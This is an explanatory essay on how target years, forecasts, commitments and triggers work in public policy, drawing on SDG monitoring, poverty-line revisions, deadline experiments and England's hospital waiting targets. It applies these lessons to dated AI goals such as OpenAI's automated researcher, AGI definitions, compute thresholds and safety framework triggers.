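# Target years in public policy and what their record implies for dated AI goals, thresholds and safety commitments

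## Targets, forecasts, commitments and triggers

A target year is a date by which a government, a company or an international body says it will have reached some result. Governments have set target years for ending poverty, cutting carbon emissions and shortening hospital waits, and researchers have had decades to study what happens when those years arrive. Artificial intelligence (AI) now has many such dates. Lawmakers set the day on which new duties begin, national plans name a year by which a country aims to lead the world in AI, and the companies that build the most capable systems announce when they hope to have built the next kind. The people who make these statements take on very different obligations, even when the wording is similar, so what counts as failure also differs.

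In October 2025, OpenAI announced an internal goal of having an automated AI researcher, a system that can itself do research on AI, by March 2028. A journalist at The Information took this as a "very specific prediction". The following June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief executive and chief scientist, was more cautious. It described an "internal belief" that by March 2028 AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of the company's research alongside its staff. In September, *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) again treated the automated researcher as a goal, reporting "strong progress toward" having it by March 2028.

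If the date is a forecast, it is a claim about the world and should be judged only on its accuracy. Forecasters commonly measure accuracy with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and a lower average over many forecasts indicates a better forecaster. Altman and Pachocki gave no probability in the June statement, only the word "may", which fits 20% and 80% equally well. Nobody will be able to score the statement, whatever happens in March 2028.

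If the date is a target, OpenAI is trying to bring the result about, and the target can be judged by whether the system arrived on time and whether having the date changed how the company used its people and computers. A company could miss by six months and still have benefited from setting the target. If the date is a commitment, OpenAI has promised the result, and investors or partners may complain of a breach if it misses the date. That reading is the weakest of the three, since Altman said when announcing the goal that the company might totally fail at it.

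This confusion is also common in software engineering. McConnell's *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation* defines an estimate as a prediction, a target as a desirable business objective, and a commitment as a promise to deliver something definite by a certain date. According to McConnell, executives who ask for an "estimate" often want a commitment, or a plan to meet a target they have already chosen.

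A *forecast* is a statement of when something will probably happen, and it binds nobody. A *dated target* is a stated result and date, set for someone who can affect whether the result comes about. A *commitment* is a named party's promise to do something, and others can identify a breach of it. A *trigger* is a condition that starts a duty when it is met, whatever the date.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its longtime investor, used to contain a trigger. Some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work. iClarified (2026) reported that an independent panel would have decided whether it had. In February 2026 the two companies said that the contract's definition of AGI had not changed. In April, as Willison (2026) pointed out, they announced new terms under which OpenAI's payments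 to Microsoft run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence runs through 2032. The companies had replaced the trigger with two dates. A date removes the need for someone to rule that a condition has been met, but unlike a trigger, it arrives whether or not events have moved as fast as expected.

### The parts of a dated target

A complete dated target has six parts: the result, the date, the measure, the owner, the judge and the consequence of missing the target. The measure is the indicator and definition that determine whether the target was met. The owner is responsible for achieving the result, and the judge, who may also be the owner, decides whether it was achieved.

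The best-known public example is the 17 Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) and their 169 targets, set out in the United Nations' *Transforming our world*, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2015. Target 1.1 is to eradicate extreme poverty by 2030. Here are its parts beside those of OpenAI's goal.

| Part | SDG target 1.1 | OpenAI's automated researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Result | No one anywhere in extreme poverty | An AI system that does AI research, "under human supervision" in the September 2026 wording |
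| Date | 2030 | March 2028 |
| Measure | People living on less than $1.25 a day in the 2015 text; the World Bank's line is now $3 | No numerical test in the September 2026 statement |
| Owner | Each national government | OpenAI |
| Judge | Governments, with figures from the World Bank and UN statisticians | OpenAI |
| Consequence of missing | No penalty; embarrassment | No penalty; embarrassment |

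The UN target is numerical but weak in almost every other respect. The resolution describes the targets as "aspirational and global" and leaves each government to set its own national ones, so all 193 states share responsibility for a worldwide failure. Reviews of progress are "voluntary and country-led".

Assessments of progress on the Sustainable Development Goals use different measures. According to the United Nations' *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026), 36 per cent of the 139 targets with trend data are on track or making moderate progress. The Sustainable Development Solutions Network, a research network, projects that the world will achieve only 16 per cent of the targets by 2030, as IISD, a sustainable development institute, reported. Both figures can be right, because the world can make moderate progress on a target for fifteen years and still miss it. A more basic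 problem is that many of the targets never had a clear endpoint. Only about 30 per cent specify a quantity to reach, according to *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026), a review by the IAEG-SDGs, the UN's expert group on the indicators. Diplomats negotiated the wording first, and statisticians then had to find indicators for targets whose wording they could not change.

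By contrast, OpenAI's goal has one owner with direct control over the work, but outsiders have almost no way to check the result. Fortune (2026) described the planned system as one that could set its own research questions, but that description falls well short of a test. For its nearer goal, an automated "research intern" by September 2026, OpenAI itself wrote the definition, took the measurements and announced whether it had met the goal.

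### Revisions and moved goalposts

A *revision* is any change to a target's date, measure or scope after its announcement. Revisions are ordinary. IISD reported that in March 2020 the UN Statistical Commission approved 36 major changes to the SDG indicators, including replacements and deletions.

The poverty line shows how much a revision can change a count. In June 2025 the World Bank raised its line from $2.15 to $3 a day, and its estimate of the number of people in extreme poverty rose by 125 million. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) separates the causes. Inflation alone would have raised the line to $2.38. New surveys, especially in India, had found the poorest people better off than older data suggested, so a $2.38 line would have cut the 2024 count from about 690 million to roughly 540 million. The $3 line raised it to 817 million. The World Bank says it still sets the line at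 the median of low-income countries' national poverty lines, but several of those countries, mostly in West Africa, had adopted better surveys and adjusted their own lines.

Our World in Data wrote that the change to the poverty line had "shifted the goalposts", and in the everyday sense it had. In the stricter sense, *goalpost-moving* is a revision by the party under judgment that makes success easier to declare or avoids a verdict. The change doesn't fit that definition, because the World Bank made it while governments are the ones under judgment, and because it made their task harder. The UN's estimate of the number of people in extreme poverty in 2025 rose from 677 million to 808 million, and its *End poverty in all its forms everywhere* calls eradication by 2030 "highly unlikely".

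Most cases are harder to judge, because the party that changes a measure nearly always has a respectable reason, and the reason is often true. The World Bank said it had better data, but a government that wanted a more favorable result would say the same. To tell an honest change from a self-serving one, an outsider needs at least the result on the old measure, which that party may have stopped collecting, and some idea of what the party knew when it made the change.

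When a goal is first worded loosely, it can be hard to tell whether it was later revised. In 2025 The Decoder reported that OpenAI's goal was a "fully autonomous" AI researcher; a year later the company described one that works under human supervision. These two statements are consistent with three explanations. OpenAI may have lowered the bar. It may have intended supervision all along, since "fully autonomous" could be the reporter's phrase. Or it may have narrowed the goal out of caution, since the same 2026 statement concedes that the company does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

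### What a newcomer needs to know about AI

A frontier AI company, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, trains general-purpose models that are nearly as capable as any that exist, or more so. A model is a program that gets its abilities from training, in which computers adjust billions of internal numbers until the program does well on a vast body of examples.

*Training compute* is the amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. It is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each can do per second, times the share of that speed achieved in practice, times the length of the run in seconds. For example, ten thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and working at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days, do about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Lawmakers like this measure because a company can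 estimate it before training begins. A compute threshold is an amount above which legal duties apply. The run in this example would exceed the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act but not the threshold of 10²⁶ in a California law.

A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Safety frameworks rely mostly on triggers rather than dates. In August 2026, preliminary evidence that OpenAI's model Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities under the company's Preparedness Framework triggered extra security rules. Staff could then run Astra only in more secure research environments. By OpenAI's count, the computing power devoted to models of that class fell by 59 per cent the following week in the training work it analysed, and most of the freed capacity went to other models.

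AGI is the most troublesome of these terms because so many forecasts depend on it. OpenAI's definition, as quoted in Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026), is "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, Hu Zhe contrasts that economic test with the researcher François Chollet's, which concerns how efficiently a system learns; DeepMind's, which compares a system's profile of mental abilities with a person's; and Anthropic's, which concerns how far a system speeds up research. One model can pass some of these tests and fail others. Results also depend on the required success rate. Hu reports that Astra could work alone for about 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80 per cent.

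The disagreement is partly about what intelligence is. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another researcher interviewed by Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less material than today's models consume. Commercial interest also makes the term vaguer. When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). A forecast of AGI by a given year therefore means little until the forecaster defines the term, and two people who name the same year may be predicting different events.

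The following are some of the main AI dates, sorted by kind. A date in a law counts here as a commitment by the lawmakers, who can also amend it.

| Kind | Statement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Anthropic, March 2025: "powerful AI" emerges | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Forecast | Ray Kurzweil, inventor and author: AI reaches human level | 2029 |
| Target | UN Secretary-General: a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons | 2026 |
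| Target | OpenAI: automated research intern; automated researcher | September 2026; March 2028 |
| Target | OpenAI, July 2023: solve the core technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI within four years | July 2027 |
| Target | China's 2017 plan: the world's main centre of AI innovation | 2030 |
| Commitment | Companies at the Seoul AI summit, May 2024: publish safety frameworks | February 2025 |
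| Commitment | EU lawmakers, in the AI Act's 2024 text: most duties begin to apply | 2 August 2026 |
| Trigger | EU and Californian compute thresholds | None |
| Trigger | Capability levels in company safety frameworks | None |

### Why a met target may prove little

Evidence about dated targets comes from economic models of why people set dates and break them, experiments on deadlines, statistical comparisons of places or periods with and without a target, tallies of targets whose year has passed, and histories of particular deadlines. Outside the experiments, nearly all of this evidence is hard to interpret because people choose their targets with some idea of what they can reach.

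McConnell notes that a commitment can be more conservative than the estimate behind it. A manager who expects to finish in May but promises August will probably keep the promise, but it will have had little effect on when the work is finished. Official advice can also encourage conservative targets. In 2013, a UN team preparing the SDGs recommended basing numerical targets on "historical and current trends", which helps avoid unrealistic targets. But suppose literacy in a country has been rising by one point a year, and the government sets a target of ten points in ten years. If the trend holds, the government will meet the target, but the target will have had no effect. A target's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and the record contains only what happened.

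The bias can also make targets look less effective than they are. A government may set a bold target where things are going badly, miss it, and still do better than it would have without one. OpenAI's dates are even harder to interpret, because when it chose them in 2025 it could see unpublished results from its own models, and outsiders could not tell whether the dates were bold or safe. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning deadlines at random, though usually for small tasks that last days or weeks.

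## Theory and experiments on why dates are set and missed

People who miss a date they set themselves may have misjudged how long the work would take, or they may have found, when the date came, that keeping the promise was no longer in their interest. Psychologists have mostly studied the misjudgment, while economists have mostly studied the broken promise.

### Promises that stop paying

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, proved that a government generally doesn't do best by choosing, at every moment, whatever policy is best from then on, even if it knows exactly what its policies will do and everyone agrees on what is desirable. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, writes that the surprise was that trouble arises even when all households are identical. Complaints about a greedy despot, or about government in a society whose members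 want different things, are easier to explain.

The proof needs only two periods. The government chooses a policy π₁ now and a policy π₂ later. The public makes a choice x₁ now and x₂ later, and S stands for how well society does overall. People look ahead, so x₁ depends partly on the π₂ they expect. A government planning at the start should therefore count what π₂ will do when it takes effect, and also what the expectation of π₂ does to people's choices today. The best plan satisfies

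(∂S/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂x₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁) = 0.

By the second period, x₁ is in the past and no policy can change it. A government that chooses its policy again at that point drops the part that begins with ∂x₁/∂π₂ and sets only the opening bracket to zero. This policy matches the original plan only if the expected policy never influenced x₁, or if x₁ made no difference to S. Otherwise the government faces *time inconsistency*, meaning that the policy that was best to promise in the first period is no longer the best one to carry out in the second.

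Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that houses there are worth 5 to their owners, floods would do damage of 10, and levees that prevent the damage cost taxpayers 8. If everyone believes the government will never build levees, nobody builds a house, because the owner would gain 5 and lose 10. Society ends up with 0. But once houses are standing, the government builds levees because they cost less than the damage. Owners foresee this and build. They gain 5, taxpayers pay 8, and society ends up with −3. The government made the sensible choice at each step, but the result was worse than if it had been unable to change its mind. Kydland and Prescott point out that a law against building on the plain would have prevented this.

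They found the same problem in economic policy. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected, so a government that has promised stable prices is tempted to create a little surprise inflation. The public learns to expect it, and the country ends up with higher inflation and no less unemployment. Governments resist a similar temptation with patents. Once someone has invented a drug, letting everyone copy it would be best for the public, yet hardly anyone proposes this, because people see that it would discourage future inventors. Economists ask instead how long a patent should last. A patent term is a dated promise, and its length is a compromise between rewarding inventors and ending their monopoly.

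Target years often arrive after the people who set them have left office. Suppose a minister announces a ban on petrol car sales in fifteen years, hoping that carmakers will start building electric-car factories now. When the date arrives, the factories have either been built or not, and the ban itself will annoy drivers. Even the same minister would be tempted to delay it. In practice a successor decides, who got none of the credit for the announcement and will take all of the blame for the ban. Kydland and Prescott blamed this kind of bad outcome on the lack of any mechanism that makes future policymakers care how expectations of their policy shape earlier choices, rather than on short-sightedness. Carmakers can foresee the temptation to delay, so a distant target may fail to change investment in its first year, long before anyone breaks it.

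Companies face the same temptation when their market changes. A firm with no close rival gives up little by promising to hold back its next product until outsiders have tested it. If three rivals are selling similar products by the time the promise falls due, the firm loses customers by waiting. This goes beyond strict time inconsistency, which arises in Kydland and Prescott's model even without new information. Here the firm has learned of new competitors, and it could have written an exception for them into the promise. A firm that wrote no exception either failed to think about rivals or preferred the goodwill that an unconditional promise earns.

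### What it takes to make a firm deliver

A small calculation shows how weak the pull of a public promise can be. A firm gains goodwill G when it promises to do something by a certain year. Delivering will cost it C = 10, in whatever units. If it fails, outsiders learn of the failure with probability q, and if they do, the firm suffers a penalty P. Breaking the promise therefore costs qP on average, and a firm that cares only about money delivers only if

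qP ≥ C.

G doesn't appear in the condition, because the firm keeps the goodwill either way.

Corporate climate targets give a rough value for q. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) reports that of 1,041 firms with emissions targets ending in 2020, 88 missed them, and the media covered three of these failures. If q is 3/88, about 3.4 per cent, then the penalty for exposure, P, must be at least 10 × 88/3, or about 293, which is 29 times the cost of keeping the promise.

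That figure is an upper estimate, because media coverage is only one route to exposure. Investors, employees, customers and campaigners may also notice. If those other routes together gave an independent 20 per cent chance of discovery, q would be about 23 per cent and the required penalty would fall to 44. The estimate also rests on three news stories, and with nine, P would be 98.

The same numbers affect which firms make promises. A firm that expects to break its word will still promise if G is larger than qP. With G = 4, P = 50 and q = 3/88, it gains 4 and expects to lose about 1.7. A firm that expected to deliver would gain 4 and lose 10, so it would not promise. When exposure is rare, the firms least likely to deliver therefore expect to lose the least by promising. A public as far-sighted as the one in Kydland and Prescott's model would notice this and give no credit for announcements.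 But Jiang and colleagues found that firms' media sentiment and environmental scores improved when they announced their targets, and that neither changed significantly when they failed to meet them.

Firms also have some control over q. The media mostly reported outcomes that the firms had themselves disclosed, according to the study's summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*. A firm about to miss its target can therefore lower q by saying nothing. In this model, a rule that forces every firm to report its result has the same effect as an enormous fine, because it raises q to 1, where a penalty of 10 is enough.

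### Harder targets and pass marks

The discussion so far has treated the target as fixed, but many organisations raise it when someone meets it, a practice called the *ratchet*. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called the use of current performance in setting future targets "an almost universal feature of economic planning". Bhaskar, in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, gives the classic case, in which planners raised a Soviet factory's plan for later years when it met or beat the current one, so its manager had reason not to do too well.

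The loss of incentive can be very large. Suppose a manager earns a bonus of 1 for each unit above target, and planners raise next year's target by half of any excess. One extra unit this year earns 1, but it also raises next year's target by 0.5, the following year's by 0.25, the year after's by 0.125 and so on, and each increase takes the same amount off that year's bonus. If the manager values money a year away at 90 per cent of its face value, these future losses add up to 0.82, which leaves a net reward of 0.18 for the extra unit. A manager who didn't discount the future would gain nothing.

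*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) tested the ratchet effect in an experiment where firms could respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. Workers held back substantially when there was no competition for them, and hardly at all when there was, whether market conditions favoured the firms or the workers. A worker who can leave does not have to accept the tougher target. A public agency usually answers to one ministry and cannot leave, so its position is closer to that of the workers who held back. The ratchet effect is weaker for a company that sets its own targets, because critics can ask for more after an early success but cannot impose it.

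Targets also distort effort when the reward is all or nothing, because extra work raises the expected reward much more for a team near the pass mark than for one far above or below it. Suppose a team gets a bonus of 100 if its score reaches 50, and luck moves the score up or down with a standard deviation of 5. A team heading for 48 has a 34 per cent chance of passing. Enough extra work to add one point raises that to 42 per cent, which is worth nearly 8 in expected bonus. A team heading for 30 has a chance of about 1 in 30,000, and an extra point is worth less than 0.01 to it or to a team heading for 70.

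A target date adds a pass-or-fail cutoff. If a country is judged only on whether it met its target by 2030, meeting it in 2031 counts the same as never meeting it, so a government far behind in 2028 has little reason to hurry. A charge that grows with each day of delay preserves some incentive, as does credit for partial progress.

### When a goal is worth having, and when to change it

The philosophers Karin Edvardsson and Sven Ove Hansson argue in *When is a goal rational?* (2005) that a goal is rational when having it helps to bring about the result, and they give four criteria. *Precision* is how clearly the agent can know what the goal requires, and *evaluability* is how well the agent can know how near it is. *Approachability* is how far the agent can move towards the goal, even if nobody will quite reach it. *Motivity* is how much the goal makes people try harder. Goals meet each criterion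 to a degree, and some work mainly by guiding action while others work mainly by motivating it.

On these criteria, the UN's target of ending extreme poverty by 2030 does well on precision and evaluability but is probably weak on motivity. OpenAI's date for its automated researcher adds urgency, but the result is so loosely defined that it is hard for anyone, including the people building it, to measure how much work is left.

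An ambitious date can motivate people and still be a poor basis for planning, and anyone who learns this halfway through has to decide whether to change it. Kydland and Prescott's result is an argument for committing to the original date, while the economics of waiting is an argument for keeping the option to revise it.

*Procrastination, Self-Imposed Deadlines and Other Commitment Devices* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2021) models someone who has one task to finish and whose cost of doing it changes at random over time. The best strategy is to wait until the cost drops below some threshold. Suppose a job is worth 8 and in any month costs either 2 or 10, with equal probability. Someone who has only one month does the job if the cost is 2 and drops it otherwise, for an average gain of 3. With two months, they can wait if the first month's cost is 10, and the average gain rises to 4.5. With three months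 it is 5.25. A tighter deadline leaves fewer chances of a low cost, which reduces what economists call the *option value* of waiting. A person with steady preferences would therefore never choose a tighter deadline.

People often choose deadlines for themselves, and the usual explanation is *present bias*. In the standard model, a person weights everything after today by an extra factor β, on top of the ordinary discount for time. Suppose a chore takes 10 units of effort today or 11 tomorrow, and β is 0.7. Tomorrow's effort feels like 7.7, so the person puts the chore off. The next day the comparison is the same, and they put it off again. This is time inconsistency within a single person, and a deadline can stop the repeated delay. The deadline helps overall only if that delay would have done more harm than the loss of flexibility does.

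The two arguments are easier to reconcile than they look. Kydland and Prescott note that a policy can depend on things everyone will be able to observe. A government can therefore commit now to a rule for changing the target later. For example, the rule could bring the date forward if the cost of a technology falls below a stated level, and have a statistics office replace a stated measurement if it proves unreliable. The World Bank's formula for its poverty line is roughly a rule of this kind. Such rules let a government use new information without giving it a choice at the moment of temptation. They work only for developments that somebody anticipated, so it matters a good deal who decides how to respond to the rest.

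### Do deadlines help people finish?

For two decades the best-known evidence that deadlines work came from *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002). In one of its studies, 99 professionals each wrote three short papers for an executive course at MIT. One section of the course had a paper due every four weeks, while students in the other chose their own due dates at the start. Late papers lost 1 per cent a day in both sections. The average final grade was 88.76 in the section with evenly spaced dates and 85.76 in the section where students chose their own.

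Their other study had 60 students proofread three ten-page documents over 21 days, each with 100 planted errors. Students earned ten cents for each error they caught and lost a dollar for each day a document was late. Twenty had one document due each week, 20 set their own deadlines, and 20 had everything due on the last day. The weekly group reportedly caught 136.1 errors on average and the last-day group only 71.1, with the self-set group in between. Readers concluded that people know they procrastinate and will set binding deadlines for themselves, but set them less well than an outsider would.

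*Psychological Science* retracted the paper on 2 September 2026 (Retraction Watch, *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*, 2026). The evidence came from spreadsheets that Ariely sent in 2006 to Kyle Hyndman, then a graduate student. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson examined the proofreading file in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026). In the last-day group, 18 of the 20 students had a "twin" who caught exactly the same number of errors on each of the three documents, and the twins' ID numbers were always ten apart. Students who did well on one document were hardly more likely to do well on the next. People usually give a round number when they estimate how many minutes they spent on something, but only 11.7 per cent of the students' estimates were round, about what chance would produce.

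In the classroom data, 13 of the 49 final grades in the section that chose its own dates did not match the formula that explained all the other grades. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson found in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* (2026) that 12 of the 13 discrepancies favoured the paper's hypothesis, and that together they produced a result a reviewer had asked for. They concluded that someone had tampered with the data in both studies.

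Wertenbroch, who never had the data, asked the journal for the retraction. In his published response, Wertenbroch (2026) accepts that "much or all of the data" are false. Ariely has said that the data cannot be trusted and that he is not sure how this happened. In a video, he gave this advice about the value of committing to a deadline: "whatever you believed in it, believe it less." The three-point gap between the two sections remains if the changes to the grades are undone, but it was weak evidence from the start because it compared two existing classes.

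Hyndman and the economist Alberto Bisin repeated the proofreading experiment in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (2025). They randomly assigned 124 people to the same three conditions and doubled the payments and penalties. The deadline condition made no detectable difference to errors found, days late or money earned. Many people never handed in their work. Even with evenly spaced deadlines, participants submitted only 52 per cent of the tasks, whereas everyone in the 2002 data had finished everything. About nine in ten of those allowed to set deadlines did so, placing them an average of 11.6, 7.8 and 4.2 days before the end.

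This result does not rule out a modest benefit from deadlines. Hyndman and Bisin chose their sample size to detect effects as large as those in the original data, which were implausibly large. Groups of about 40 have a good chance of revealing a difference of 0.6 standard deviations or more, but they could easily miss a smaller one. The direction of the difference was also inconsistent. Hyndman and Bisin had run an almost identical experiment with 120 people a year earlier, and a 2024 draft of the paper reported that the group with evenly spaced deadlines completed the fewest tasks. In the 2025 run, that group completed the most. Neither difference was larger than chance could explain.

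In *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, Bisin and Hyndman (2020) paid 278 New York University students to alphabetize lists of 150 or 200 words in their own time. Students had either one week to do a single task for $20 or two weeks to do three tasks for $15 each. A list with any mistake earned nothing, and the software rejected it without showing where the mistake was. Many students chose to set deadlines, especially those who rated themselves less conscientious. Deadlines did not raise the number of tasks students finished, whether the experimenters or the students set them.

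The reason seems to be that many students started close to the deadline, made an error and had no time left to fix it. Once students gave up on one task, they very likely made no attempt at the later ones. The pass-mark arithmetic would not predict that, because each task paid separately. Discouragement seems a better explanation, or perhaps the students had just learned how tedious the job was.

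An experiment by Burger, Charness and Lynham (2011), which Hyndman and Bisin summarise, is closer to the way governments use milestones. Students could earn $95 by logging 75 hours of study in a particular place over five weeks, and nothing if they fell short. Some also had to log about 12 hours in each of the first four weeks. Over 60 per cent of those without weekly minimums finished, compared with about 40 per cent of those with them. The minimums gave students more ways to fail and took away their freedom to make up a bad week later.

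Wertenbroch's response separates two claims that the 2002 paper had joined: that people want ways to bind themselves, and that deadlines improve their performance. The field studies he lists, of savings accounts, smoking and work contracts, support the first. Some of these devices also change behaviour, and Bisin and Hyndman cite several studies in which savings products with commitment features led people to save more. The evidence that deadlines improve performance is now thin. Setting a deadline shows that someone wants help with self-control, and a government that writes a target into law can fairly be read the same way, but it doesn't follow that the deadline will help.

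Goals for how much to achieve have a far better record. In *Goals Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) acknowledge that hundreds of studies in many countries have found that specific, challenging goals raise performance, but argue that managers overuse them and ignore the side effects. A dated target combines a level and a date, and the experimental support is mostly for the level.

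### Near misses and bad estimates

Goals can encourage cheating, which matters when the people responsible for a target also measure whether it is met. *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) reports a laboratory experiment in which people made words from sets of letters and scored their own work. Those who missed a specific goal were more likely to cheat than those told to do their best. This held whether or not money depended on the goal, so wanting to have met it was enough to prompt cheating. Cheating was most common among people who had fallen just short.

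One would expect that pattern from a pass mark, because a person one word short can succeed with a smaller lie than a person six words short. Anyone checking for cheating should therefore look hardest at targets that were narrowly met. People also game targets outside the laboratory. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, mentions college administrators who left out students with low test scores to reach a target pass rate, and economists have since measured similar gaming in hospitals and schools.

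*The dark side of consecutive high performance goals*, a later laboratory study, links a series of high goals to unethical behaviour and proposes that constant striving depletes people's self-control. Psychologists have since had trouble reproducing the depletion effect that this explanation relies on, so the link deserves less confidence than the earlier finding on near misses.

Most missed dates can be explained without dishonesty. In the best-known study in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), 37 psychology students expected to need an average of 33.9 days to finish their final-year theses. They took 55.5 days, 64 per cent longer. Their average estimate for how long it would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could was 48.6 days, which was still 6.9 days too short.

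Buehler and colleagues attributed the error to people imagining a plan and its steps while giving little weight to how long similar jobs took them before. When reminded of past delays, people explain them away as one-off events. They did not underestimate other people's completion times. *Backward planning*, a later paper on the same bias, notes that researchers have documented it for personal, academic and work-related tasks, even when people know that similar tasks have run over. Brunnermeier and colleagues (2008), in *The Planning Fallacy*, pair it with a habit of leaving most of the work to the end, as Bisin and Hyndman's students did.

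Penalties don't correct this kind of error. A team that sincerely but wrongly believes it needs 34 days will miss a 34-day deadline however large the fine. It would do better to ask an outsider for the estimate, or to look up how long the last ten such projects took. An observer can sometimes tell the two kinds of failure apart by what happens to the work. After a bad estimate, the work usually continues and finishes late. If keeping the promise no longer benefits whoever made it, spending tends to stop before the date, and nobody announces a new one.

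### From three weeks to ten years

Random assignment kept people in the deadline experiments from picking dates they already expected to meet. But the tasks were small and tedious, the pay was low, and most participants were students working alone.

The experiments left out several of the forces in the theory. No student announced a date to the public and gained goodwill for it, handed the task to a successor who disliked it, or redefined what counted as a finished list. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the experiments about time inconsistency between one office-holder and the next, or about how public exposure affects promises. The students also did not have to coordinate with anyone, which is one of the best reasons for an organisation to have a date. For example, a power company, a carmaker and a ministry that must all be ready at the same time need to agree on when that is.

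The findings about individual judgment probably apply more widely, because an organisation's schedule is built largely from people's estimates of their own work, and adding up those estimates does not remove a bias they all share. Organisations are better placed than thesis writers to keep records of past projects and to ask someone outside the team. But a contractor who wants the job, or a company that wants investors, may deliberately name a date that it privately doubts, which Buehler's students had no motive to do.

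Both the benefits and the drawbacks of fixing a date grow with time. Little news arrives in three weeks, so a proofreader with a fixed deadline loses only a few chances to work on a better day. Over ten years, prices change and technologies fail or arrive early, so being able to revise the date becomes much more valuable. The temptation to revise it for bad reasons also grows, because the people who made the promise have had time to benefit from the credit and leave.

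## Statistical studies of how public targets change behaviour

Governments almost never assign targets at random, so researchers estimate a target's effect by comparing places that had it with places that did not, or the years after it with the years before. They have to argue that the places or years without the target show roughly what would have happened without it elsewhere or later, and critics usually dispute this assumption.

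### Hospital waits in England and Scotland

Britain's taxpayer-funded National Health Service (NHS) has long rationed non-emergency treatment by making people wait. In 1999 the UK government handed responsibility for health policy in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to new administrations there, and in 2000 it set a limit on how long patients in England could wait for admission to hospital. The limit was 18 months by March 2001 and fell in yearly steps to 15, 12 and 9 months, then to 6 months by December 2005. Ministers published each hospital's results, gave successful managers more freedom and could dismiss those who failed, a combination that became known as "targets and terror". Scotland kept an older 12-month guarantee, which it barely enforced, and published no results for individual hospitals.

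Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared the two countries using a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (England after − England before) − (Scotland after − Scotland before).

Subtracting the Scottish change from the English one removes any fixed difference between the countries and anything that affected both alike. The remaining difference is the effect of the policy, provided English waits would otherwise have changed as Scottish ones did. By this measure, the targets cut the share of listed patients who had waited over six months by 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the data. The lower estimate is about a fifth of the 1997 level. The cut was about 60 per cent for waits of over a year, which the targets addressed first.

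In December 2002 nearly 109,000 people were waiting for treatment in Scotland, but the official statistics left out about 30,000 of them, including people who had postponed treatment and those whom doctors judged a low priority. Scotland met its 12-month guarantee on the published count but would have missed it if it had counted patients as England did. Propper and colleagues therefore compared the two countries using three sets of data, and England improved relative to Scotland in all of them.

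A second paper, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), measured waits in days. It estimated that the policy cut the average wait by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait by 55 days, relative to Scotland. Much of the gap opened because Scottish waits grew. After allowing for a trend common to both countries, the average wait lengthened by an estimated 12 days in Scotland after 2000 and shortened by less than one day in England. This suggests that the target mainly stopped English waits from lengthening. Waits in Wales and Northern Ireland also worsened in these years, which supports the idea that English waits would have grown without the target. But Scotland deliberately gave waiting times less attention after 1999, and to the extent that this lengthened its waits, the comparison overstates the English policy's effect.

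The two papers also cannot separate the effect of the targets from the effects of the sanctions, publicity and extra money that came with them. When Propper and colleagues controlled for health spending or staff numbers in the first paper, the estimated effect shrank but did not disappear.

Shorter waits could have led to worse care, and the second paper tested for this. English hospitals admitted 11 per cent more non-emergency patients than the comparison with Scotland would predict. They treated no fewer emergencies and did not send people home sooner. The death rate within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, and the death rate after heart attacks fell by 2.1 points. Heart attacks are emergencies, which the waiting list does not affect, so other things were probably improving in England at the same time. Those improvements could have hidden some harm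 from the targets.

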